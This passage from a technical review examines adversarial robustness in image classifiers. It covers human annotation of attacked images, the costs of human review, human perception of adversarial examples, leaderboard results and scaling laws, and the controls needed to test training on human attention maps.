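They measured robustness by the accuracy-robustness area (ARA). If one plots a network's accuracy against the size of attack allowed, the ARA is the area between that curve and the accuracy of a naive guess. The size of an attack is the root-mean-square change to the pixel values, where 1 is the change from an all-black to an all-white image. If accuracy falls in a straight line from A and reaches the naive accuracy N at attack size S, then

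$$\text{ARA}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,S\,(A-N)$$

A CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to 10% at S = 0.04 has an ARA of ½ × 0.04 × 0.7, or 0.014.

| Images added after annotation | Clean accuracy | ARA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 0.0129 |
| 448 | 82.7% | 0.0128 |
| 1,331 | 82.6% | 0.0133 |

The first 448 images made no real difference. With 1,331, the area grew by about 3%, or 0.0004, which Woods and colleagues call "a modest quantitative improvement". By the straight-line formula, the attack size at which the network does no better than guessing rises from about 9.1 grey levels to 9.3. The gain is probably real, because similar networks varied by only about 0.0001 between training runs. However, adding adversarial training to a related network raised its area by 30%, from 0.0151 to 0.0197, without any annotators.

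The CIFAR-10 test also had no control network trained on attacked images selected without human judgements, but a smaller experiment on chest X-rays did. The task was to tell whether part of an X-ray contained a lung nodule, with 199 X-rays for training and 48 for testing. An annotator judged 150 attacked images and marked 46 as unchanged. Adding these 46 to the training data raised the ARA from 0.00057 to 0.00095. Adding 46 chosen at random from the 150, regardless of the annotator's answers, lowered it to 0.00049.

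Woods and colleagues conclude that the annotations were very important, but their control doesn't show that human checking beats using smaller perturbations, which need no checking. On average, only about 14 of the control's 46 random images would have been ones that the annotator had marked as unchanged, so up to two thirds may have had a wrong label. The control shows only that wrong labels do harm. Woods and colleagues warn that the gain may be inflated because they had only 48 test images. Two of the researchers, who are engineers and not radiologists, supplied the annotations.

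The answers were uncertain even on CIFAR-10, where the two annotators agreed on 72 of the 106 images they both judged (68%). High-confidence attacks on a robust network tend to produce in-between images, which people disagree about.

### How many answers a network would need

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 1,331 answers come to about one for every 38 images. Each answer covers one of the vast number of possible perturbations of an image.

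A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so it can change in 3,072 independent directions. Two random directions are almost at right angles. Moving an image by a distance of 1 along one typically moves it only about 1/√3072, or 0.018, along the other, so an annotator's answer about one random perturbation gives very little information about another. If a network needed a separate answer for every independent direction around every training image, annotators would need to give 154 million answers, which would take about 213,000 hours at five seconds each.

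The true number should be much lower, because a network that learns from one image also changes its behaviour on others. The choice of questions matters too. Suppose annotators check copies of an image with random noise added, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each pixel value. The noise has a typical l2 length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. If the boundary between classes is flat and the classifier is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.23, so an attacker needs a change only about one twenty-fourth as long as the noise. Reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one copy in a million, would only about double that distance, to 0.48.

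Asking about attacked images, as Woods and colleagues did, uses annotators' time far better than asking about random ones. But the answers concern the weaknesses of the network used to generate the images. After the network is retrained, an attacker looks for new weaknesses, and the annotators have to start again. Woods and colleagues did only one round of annotation and retraining.

Adversarial training computes new attacks throughout training. In one study, CIFAR-10 networks went through the training data 200 times. Attacking all 50,000 training images on every pass would produce 10 million attacked images, and a person who checked each one for five seconds would need about 14,000 hours. People therefore can't replace the automatic search for attacks, and their judgements are best kept for cases where limiting the change to an image doesn't guarantee that its correct label stays the same.

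### Checking a classifier's answers in use

People can also help after training. An automatic detector flags suspicious images, for example by comparing the classifier's answer with the parts in the image, and a person checks each flagged image before anyone acts on the answer.

The amount of work for people checking flagged images depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million images a day and 100 of them are attacked. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean images will flag 90 attacked images and 9,999 clean ones. At ten seconds each, these 10,089 images take about 28 hours to check, which is a day's work for about four people.

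| False alarm rate | Flags per day | Attacked images among them | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,080 | 1 in 1,112 | 278 hours |
| 1% | 10,089 | 1 in 112 | 28 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 1 in 12 | 3 hours |

UnMask's false alarm rate of 9.66% would put it close to the first row. In every row, the detector misses 10 of the 100 attacked images, so reviewers never see them. Catching all 100 would add only ten flags to the reviewers' workload. Reducing false alarms would change the workload much more, but a detector that flags fewer clean images usually misses more attacks.

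Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the attacked images they review and wrongly reject 1% of the clean ones, the whole system stops 81 attacks out of 100 and rejects about 100 clean images a day. A reviewer who sees only one real attack in every 112 flagged images may also become less careful over time and miss more attacks.

A reviewer doesn't need to spot the perturbation if they name the object without seeing the classifier's answer, because the system can then compare the two labels. This works well for everyday objects because people can ignore small perturbations. It works less well for chest X-rays or a thousand similar categories, where an ordinary reviewer can't label the image reliably and would need help from the model.

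### Explanations that an attacker can change

One way to help people judge these images is to give them an importance map, which shows the parts of the image that most influenced the model's decision. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, a short position paper with no experiments, starts from the observation that users generally can't detect adversarial images by eye and so rely on such maps. For instance, a map might show that a classifier labelled an image "bird" because of a patch of carpet.

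But an attacker can also change the map, with the kind of attack that Gong and colleagues used on importance maps. In the position paper's illustration, the map of one attacked image reveals the attacker's target class, while the map of another hides it. A reviewer who trusts the second map is worse off than one who saw no map, because the map gives them a false reason to accept a wrong answer.

This attack changes only the image, whereas Piland and colleagues trained their models to produce manipulated maps. An attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values, which leaves plenty of freedom to satisfy a second condition besides producing the wrong label.

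Importance maps can also mislead a reviewer when nobody has tampered with them. Woods and colleagues compared attacks with Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights the image regions behind a classifier's decision. In their chest X-ray example, the attack changed quite different regions from the ones Grad-CAM highlighted. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the maps for "cat" and "truck" were almost the same.

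Woods and colleagues propose using the attack itself as the explanation, by showing the reviewer how the image would have to change for the network to become more confident in a given class. In one example, the network had correctly labelled a cat. The version that made it more confident had a blacker body and almost no face, so the face had apparently counted as evidence against "cat". Someone who clicks on a cat's face to mark it as important would not have guessed this from the correct label or from a heat map. The method gives readable pictures only for robust networks, and the study did not test whether the pictures help reviewers make better decisions.

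*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* suggests comparing the classifier's explanation with a second model's prediction of where people would look. A disagreement might mean that someone has manipulated the image, that the class has few distinctive features, or that the classifier is faulty. But disagreement is normal even on unaltered photographs. In the tests by Fel and colleagues, which used such photographs, no ordinary network's maps reached more than 38% of the agreement between people. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore go off constantly, and people would spend a lot of time checking it. A harmonized network might make the alarm more useful, since its maps usually match human ones on clean images. Nobody in the work discussed here has tried this, and the position paper notes that deep models of human attention are also vulnerable to adversarial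 attacks.

It also suggests developing explanations that are harder to manipulate and studying how people use them. The paper describes a prototype in which users sort cards, each showing an image and its Grad-CAM map, into "benign" and "poisoned" (images that an attacker has planted in training data). A detector learns from their choices. The tool is meant to help find out whether analysts detect attacks better than automatic detectors do, which explanations convince them, and whether more robust explanations improve their performance. The paper does not answer these questions.

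### Attacked photographs at a glance

Human review depends on people seeing the right object in an attacked image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attacks on neural networks also affect people who see an image only briefly.

The researchers made the attacks as likely as possible to work on human vision. Each perturbation had to fool ten networks at once, and most attacks that do this also fool networks outside the group. They also gave the networks a first layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does, with less detail away from the centre. Each pixel could change by up to 32 grey levels, four times the usual 8, so the changes were visible.

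The 38 participants saw each photograph for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of a high-contrast pattern to cut short further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Some photographs were clean, and some had a perturbation designed to push a classifier's answer towards the other animal. As a control, others had the same perturbation turned upside down, so that it kept its strength and texture but no longer lined up with the picture. The upside-down version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

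| Choice | Participants | Less accurate with the attack than on clean images | Less accurate with the attack than with it upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the attack had no effect, about half of the participants in each row would do worse by chance. Another condition tested whether the perturbation pushes people towards a particular class or just makes the picture harder to see. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, they chose the class the perturbation targeted more than half the time.

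*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect. Its first experiment has the same design and numbers of participants, so it apparently uses the same data. The attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66, a medium-sized effect. The same attacks fooled the test networks on 57% to 89% of images.

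Elsayed and colleagues found that viewers with no time limit generally named the right object. They suggest that feedback between brain areas, which takes time, may help people resist such attacks. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog task without a time limit, and people still made more errors on attacked images (13.5%) than on control images (8.9%). The researchers think the perturbations may have covered details that people need to tell the animals apart. If reviewers had the same error rate on the 90 attacked images in the workload example, they would get about 12 wrong. But an attacker who needs to avoid notice would have to use much weaker changes.

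### Guessing what the network saw

People might also help by predicting a network's mistakes. For example, a driver who sees odd marks on a speed limit sign might guess which number a car's camera will read. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the machine's answer.

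Half of the experiments used patterns that look like no particular object, such as a golden blob that a network classifies as a bagel with high confidence. Another used images that looked like television static. The remaining three used handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with altered surfaces. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. That share ranged from 81% to 98%. They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify images.

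Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. Participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, so guessing would produce one match with the network on average, and anyone with two matches counted as agreeing with it. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with a single match. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to compute how often people chose the network's label.

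| Images and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
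| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The second column is much more useful for judging a defence, though both are correct. With 48 labels, people failed to predict the network's answer nine times out of ten, and none of the 335 participants matched it on even half of the images.

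Five new experiments showed how much the remaining agreement depends on the choice of labels and images. In one, 200 people each saw ten patterns with four possible labels. When the wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 25% (d = 1.54). When the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5% (d = 0.30). For example, a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano could just as well be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp.

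People's agreement with the network could fall below chance when the patterns were replaced with others that the network put in the same classes with equal confidence. Agreement was at chance for static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues generated themselves. Choosing images that fooled more networks didn't raise agreement either. Two networks agreed with each other on more than 90% of the images chosen to fool ten networks, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10% when the wrong labels were plausible.

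People therefore can't be relied on to predict a network's wrong answers. This low agreement makes people more useful as reviewers, because they can catch mistakes they don't share with the network. Someone who sees no volcano in the orange curve, for example, will question the label. These experiments provide little evidence about everyday review, though, because most of the pictures were not photographs of anything. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could guess the network's answer when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel. Most of the defences described so far aim to resist this kind of attack.

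### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested small perturbations, of up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels, and let people take as long as they liked. When people name an object, the original picture largely determines their answer, so the researchers instead showed two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class.

In one experiment, 389 participants compared two versions of an image, one perturbed to be more cat-like for the networks and the other to be less cat-like. In another, 396 participants compared an image perturbed towards the wrong class with one that had the same perturbation flipped left to right. In a third, 389 participants compared a version perturbed towards one wrong class with a version perturbed towards another. For example, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more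 like a cat.

In all three experiments, people tended to choose the same version as the networks. On average, they did so 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two, and the effect grew with the perturbation budget. Even a budget of 2 grey levels had a measurable effect, with d between 0.18 and 0.20. At that budget in the omelette experiment, people chose the targeted version on 52% of trials, while a network that wasn't used to create the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. Those scores would result from following the perturbation on 4% and 71% of trials respectively and guessing on the rest.

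The omelette experiment is the best evidence that people respond to the content of the perturbation. People gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on whether they were asked about cats or the other class, so a general preference for the sharper or cleaner image can't explain the result.

This weakens the idea that attacks change only features that people do not use, since people are evidently a little sensitive to the same patterns. But slightly preferring one version of an omelette image to another is very different from calling an omelette a cat. When participants classified single images, they made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. The small attacks in these experiments should rarely change the answer of a reviewer who has enough time and is looking at an ordinary photograph.

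The type of network also affected people's judgements. In another experiment, 396 people compared images from attacks on a convolutional network with images from attacks on a self-attention network, which works like a vision transformer. They judged the images from the self-attention network more like the target class about 60% to 63% of the time (d = 0.91). The perturbations for that network followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and the network relied somewhat more on shape. As networks use features closer to those humans use, people may find attacks on them more meaningful.

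### When the right answer changes

An attack on a very robust network may have to change an image so much that the original label is no longer right. Most tests of robustness ignore this possibility. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the clean image, and assume that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. They acknowledge that this definition would fail for an attack that fools people who have unlimited time to look at the image. If people's considered judgement determines the correct label, then a picture of a cat that has been changed until people see a dog should be labelled a dog.

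Some attacked images in standard tests no longer match their original labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small study in which people labelled CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the paper's most robust model. The paper estimates that, because of these mismatches, people would reach only about 90% accuracy on attacked images.

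If that estimate is right, a classifier that always agreed with people would score about 90% on this test. One that scored 97% would have to be using traces of the original object that people can't see. The study was small, and the figure may not apply to larger photographs because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

The question that Woods and colleagues asked their annotators could be most useful for checking such tests. A person can check a test set of a few thousand images and remove those whose class has changed, but nobody could check the millions that adversarial training produces. Two annotators agreed on only 68% of such images, so several people would have to judge each one, and some images may have no right answer.

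## Robustness without feature annotations

The image classifiers with the highest adversarial accuracy learned from labelled images alone, without masks, click maps or part labels. Their developers used adversarial training and improved it mainly with more training images, larger networks and more computing power.

### The highest reported accuracies

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published defences by accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes any defence that has zero gradients, gives random answers or runs an optimisation while it classifies, because such defences often only make gradient-based attacks harder. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, it uses the lower accuracy.

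The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in April 2026, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had 73.71% adversarial accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. The network is a 94-layer WideResNet with about 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes of smaller networks in the same family. It trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different generated images and CIFAR-10's own images.

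The second entry adds an operation to the same network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that used a smooth substitute for the operation's gradient reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

Some papers report higher figures outside the leaderboard. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable, adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to each image and then smooths it with an edge-preserving filter, a choice partly inspired by human vision. An adversarially trained network with this preprocessing scored 74.32% under standard AutoAttack. The version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over the random noise is more suitable for this defence, and it lowered the score to 73.00%, which does not beat the record. Stalder and colleagues also suspect that gradient masking explains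 some of the improvement they measured at larger budgets, because most of that improvement disappeared under an attack they designed for the filter.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet models at a budget of 4/255. The best is Swin-L, a transformer with 196.5 million parameters, with 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack. These figures come from 1,000 images, so the AutoAttack figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. At the same budget, part labels raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 38.1% to 39.1%. The 23-point gap between Swin-L and the part-supervised network is far larger than any gain from part labels, but it can't be attributed to size alone, because Swin-L is about eight times as large and was also trained differently.

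### Generated images and larger networks

Adversarial training needs a lot of data because the network has to learn the right answer for a whole region around each training image. A large network trained on only the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 can learn to resist attacks on those images and still do much worse on attacked test images. Researchers therefore train an image generator on CIFAR-10 and use it to produce millions of new labelled images. The table shows some of the results that Croce and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

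| Year and network | Added images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021, ResNet-18 | Generated | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| 2021, WideResNet-28-10 | Generated | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | Generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023, WideResNet-70-16 | Generated, better quality | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024, WideResNet-94-16 | Generated, 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

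WideResNet-70-16 gained more than 13 points between 2020 and 2023 without getting larger. Generated images probably account for most of this, although the training recipes also changed. In 2021, a small ResNet-18 trained with generated images did better than the much larger WideResNet-70-16 had without them. Size also helped, as the largest of the three 2021 networks, all from the same project, beat the smallest by 7.6 points.

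The generated images need to be realistic. Researchers measure this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, increasing the number of steps the generator used to refine each image from 5 to 20 lowered its FID from 35.54 to 1.82. A network trained entirely on generated images in the same study reached 71.7%, better than any earlier result. The only human judgements used were the labels of the original CIFAR-10 images, which the generator learned from.

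### A scaling law and its ceiling

The same study trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted formulas to their losses. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, one of these formulas comes to

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The Greek letters and A, B and E are constants fitted to the training runs (ε here is not the perturbation budget). The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. The last term is a floor that depends only on image quality. The floor is 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a perfect one. The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images, so a floor above zero means that some errors remain however large the network and dataset become.

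Training a network takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. For the record network, that is about 1.4 × 10²¹. Much of this comes from running ten PGD steps on every batch, which makes each training step take about nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Additional computing is best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, so a tenfold increase allows roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many images. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. The 2023 record network had 267 million parameters, while a network with 79 million, trained on more images with the same computing, reached 71.59%.

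The formula predicts that adversarial accuracy would level off near 90% with a perfect generator and unlimited computing. Reaching that level would need about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 700 million times as many as the record network used. The study estimates that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

The 90% figure depends on a very long extrapolation and on converting a predicted loss into an accuracy. The study supports it by estimating that people would reach about the same accuracy on the attacked images. This agreement is less convincing than it looks, because only three people took part, all from the research team, and the estimate assumes that they would have been right on every image the network classified correctly. The attacked images also came from one network, and attacks on another might produce more or fewer images that people misread.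 Excluding the 727 images that the study judged no longer to fit their labels raises the record network's score to 79.49%, which is still well short of perfect. The limit applies to this network design, training method and budget, and a better method could have a different limit.

### The price of a percentage point

Stalder and colleagues fitted a line to earlier CIFAR-10 results and found that adversarial accuracy rose by about 4.2 points for every tenfold increase in training FLOPs. Each additional point therefore takes about 1.7 times as much computing. Improving on the record by one point would take about 10²¹ additional FLOPs, or about 700 hours on one processor at the speed assumed in the 3,000-year estimate. At $3 per processor-hour, that would cost about $2,000.

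That estimate is low, since real training rarely runs at a processor's top speed. It also leaves out image generation and trial runs, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits* used more than 10²² FLOPs across all its experiments. Each further point should take more compute as accuracy approaches the ceiling.

PartImageNet++ provides the clearest evidence of what annotation costs. Its 8,000 hours of annotation work led to a gain in robustness of about one point at 4/255. At the $8 an hour that Clicktionary paid its players, the annotation would cost $64,000, not including the cost of training the classifier.

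The two prices are not directly comparable, although computing looks much cheaper. The computing price is for adding a point to 73.7% accuracy on small CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, while the annotation price is for adding a point to 38.1% on ImageNet at 4/255. No comparable fit of accuracy to computing is available for ImageNet. Masks can also be reused, so their cost per network falls each time another team trains with them, whereas computing has to be paid for again with every new network. Nobody has tested whether part labels would still add a point to a network as robust as Swin-L.

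Li and colleagues' experiments allow a fairer comparison because they use the same dataset and attacks. In these experiments, the improved training recipe increased robustness more than the part labels did, and it needed no annotation.

Other studies don't show how much a gain in robustness costs. Part labels slightly lowered adversarial accuracy in Sitawarin and colleagues' PGD-trained models, so no cost per gain can be calculated. There are no AutoAttack results for networks trained on ClickMe maps.

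People also couldn't annotate generated data by hand fast enough. Outlining the parts in 300 million images would take 25 million hours at five minutes each, so a network would have to produce nearly all the masks.

### Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

Adversarial training can make a network's input gradients look more meaningful to people, even without human annotations of important features. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, show this by changing a picture of a bird until a network calls it a ship. Ship-like shapes gradually appear as the permitted change grows if the network was adversarially trained, whereas with an ordinary network the picture still looks like a bird covered in noise.

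Helland and VanHoudnos argue that the ordinary loss and a penalty on the gradient are together enough to produce recognisable gradients. Their explanation, like Gong and colleagues' derivation, starts from the observation that adversarial training with a small perturbation budget roughly minimises the sum of the two. The ordinary loss positions the boundary between the classes, and the penalty makes the network's output change smoothly.

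A linear classifier with two pixels shows how this could work. Suppose the first pixel averages 0.3 in cats and −0.3 in dogs, and varies a lot between pictures of the same animal (standard deviation 0.3). The second averages only 0.02 in cats and −0.02 in dogs, but hardly varies (standard deviation 0.01). If the pixels vary independently and training minimises the squared error plus c times the squared length of the gradient, each weight is proportional to

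$$w_i\propto\frac{m_i}{\sigma_i^2+c}$$

where m is the pixel's average in cats and σ its standard deviation. Without a penalty, the weights are in the ratio 3.3 to 200, so the gradient consists almost entirely of the faint pixel. With c = 1, the ratio is 0.275 to 0.020, and the visible pixel has 14 times the weight of the faint one. The average cat differs from the average dog by 15 times as much at the first pixel as at the second. The penalised gradient therefore looks very much like the average cat minus the average dog, which a person could recognise.

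For deep networks the evidence is qualitative, because Helland and VanHoudnos judged the pictures by eye. They found that training methods that gave less robustness also gave less recognisable perturbations. They avoid calling the gradients "interpretable" because they aren't sure such pictures explain how a network classifies images.

A recognisable gradient may also highlight places other than those people consider important. For example, it could show both a clear bird and the branch it sits on. The adversarially trained networks that Fel and colleagues tested did not match human click maps closely.

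Ganz, Kawar and Elad tested the converse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2023). They trained classifiers without attacked images, and added a loss that turned the gradient for each class towards a target direction. In one version, the targets came from an image generator. The resulting networks were considerably more robust than ordinary ones. This makes it plausible that shaping gradients can help, but the targets contain much more information than a click map, which shows only where to look. The targets describe how every pixel should change to make the picture look more like a given class. The result therefore gives only indirect support to the neural harmonizer, whose networks were easier to fool than adversarially trained ones even under a weak attack.

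### Robust networks and backgrounds

If robustness led networks to use the features people use, adversarial training should make them rely more on the object and less on its surroundings. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, and Visual Attributes, found the opposite in ResNets. They collected object masks for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They then added random noise to the object or to the background of roughly 5,000 test images, at seven strengths with ten trials each, and compared the accuracies:

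$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their mean. RFS stands for relative foreground sensitivity. Multiplied by 100, it gives the same values as the relative core sensitivity in Heo and colleagues' experiments. A high score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background.

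Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and retrained only a final layer for the ten classes. All the networks had at least 90% clean accuracy, so differences in basic ability should matter little. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of any group, far below those of ordinary ResNets. The size of the attacks used in training made little difference.

A low score could also mean that a network has become less sensitive to noise on the object, but a second test suggests that these networks do depend more on the background. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced the background with plain grey, the adversarially trained ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy.

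Moayeri and colleagues also measured how well each network's Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object masks. The overlaps were similar even for networks with very different noise scores, so someone looking only at the maps would have concluded that adversarial training hardly changed the networks' use of backgrounds.

These networks were trained against l2 attacks, and the theory in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* predicts that training with that norm increases reliance on shortcuts. The noise test therefore doesn't show that every kind of adversarial training has this effect.

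### Robust networks and human categories

Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust networks put pictures in the same categories as people do. They used the four ImageNet models that include Swin-L and generated pictures on which two of them strongly disagreed. To make one picture, they gave each model a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A search algorithm then adjusted the input to an image generator to lower

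$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

where the two terms contain the probability that the first model gives its target A and the probability that the second gives its target B. The sum is close to zero only when both models are confident in different answers. The algorithm tried many inputs and kept those that worked best. It needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

With eight classes and six pairs of models, this produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two target classes with no time limit and stating how sure they were. Ten people saw each picture.

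| Whose answers | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|
| The two models that the picture was made to divide | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The other two of the four models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust models | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| One other person | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | About 86% |

The design partly determines the first row, which looks like the most damaging result. The two models give opposite answers to each picture, so exactly one agrees with any given person, and the four models must average 50%. A model could still have scored well above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who judged as one of the models does, that model reached about 86%. The first row therefore shows that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the others, but not how far the four as a group are from people.

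The 17 other models provide better evidence, because nobody used them to make or choose the pictures. They agreed with people on 67.3% of judgements on average, 14 percentage points less than people agreed with one another. Models that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people more often, and none of the six correlations with size, clean accuracy or adversarial accuracy was significant.

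The researchers built these pictures to make robust models disagree, so agreement on everyday photographs would be much higher. The pictures also lie outside the small regions around natural photographs where adversarial training controls a network's answers. The study included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small images in which people mostly sided with a robust model against an ordinary one. Their own results show that a very robust network need not categorise as people do.

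### Controls for the content of human judgement

Robustness can improve for many other reasons, so a network trained on human maps needs several controls. The most basic is a network with the same architecture, images, training schedule and amount of tuning, but no maps. A gain over this control shows that the extra loss term helps, but it might help for reasons unrelated to what people know about the images.

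Training on shuffled maps, where each image gets another image's map, tests whether the maps' content matters. Shuffling keeps the maps' smoothness, size and tendency to be brightest near the middle, but breaks the connection between each map and its image. Training on a central blob, such as the average of all the ClickMe maps, tests more specifically whether favouring the middle of every image is enough. Training on maps made by a model, which do correspond to their images, tests whether a person has to supply the maps.

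Suppose a network has 30% adversarial accuracy when trained without maps, 33% with either shuffled maps or a central blob, 35% with maps made by a model, and 36% with human maps. The human maps appear to add six percentage points, but three of these would come from favouring the middle of the image, two from information a model could supply, and only one would depend on people.

The studies of annotation discussed above include only some of these controls, and few of them with strong attacks.

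| Control | Closest comparisons |
|---|---|
| Equal training without annotations | Sitawarin and colleagues and Li and colleagues, both with AutoAttack; KC and Zhang, with a one-step attack and less tuning of the control |
| Shuffled annotations | Han and colleagues compared real clicks with random points, on unattacked images; Woods and colleagues compared checked images with randomly chosen ones |
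| Central blob | Fel and colleagues used one to judge agreement with human maps, but did not train on it |
| Annotations made without people | Ross and colleagues used a network's own gradients as masks, against shortcuts; Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used the known positions of inserted sentences, in text |

Sitawarin and colleagues and Li and colleagues used masks from segmenters trained on human masks, so these don't count as the last kind of control. A map from an adversarially trained network, or from a segmenter trained without the annotations, would be suitable.

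Linsley and colleagues trained two architectures without the neural harmonizer as controls, but none of the reported attacks on harmonized networks included a control trained on shuffled maps or a central blob. Both controls would take little extra work because the ClickMe maps already exist. Each version would need several training runs to distinguish a real difference from chance, because the gains from part labels are often only one or two points.
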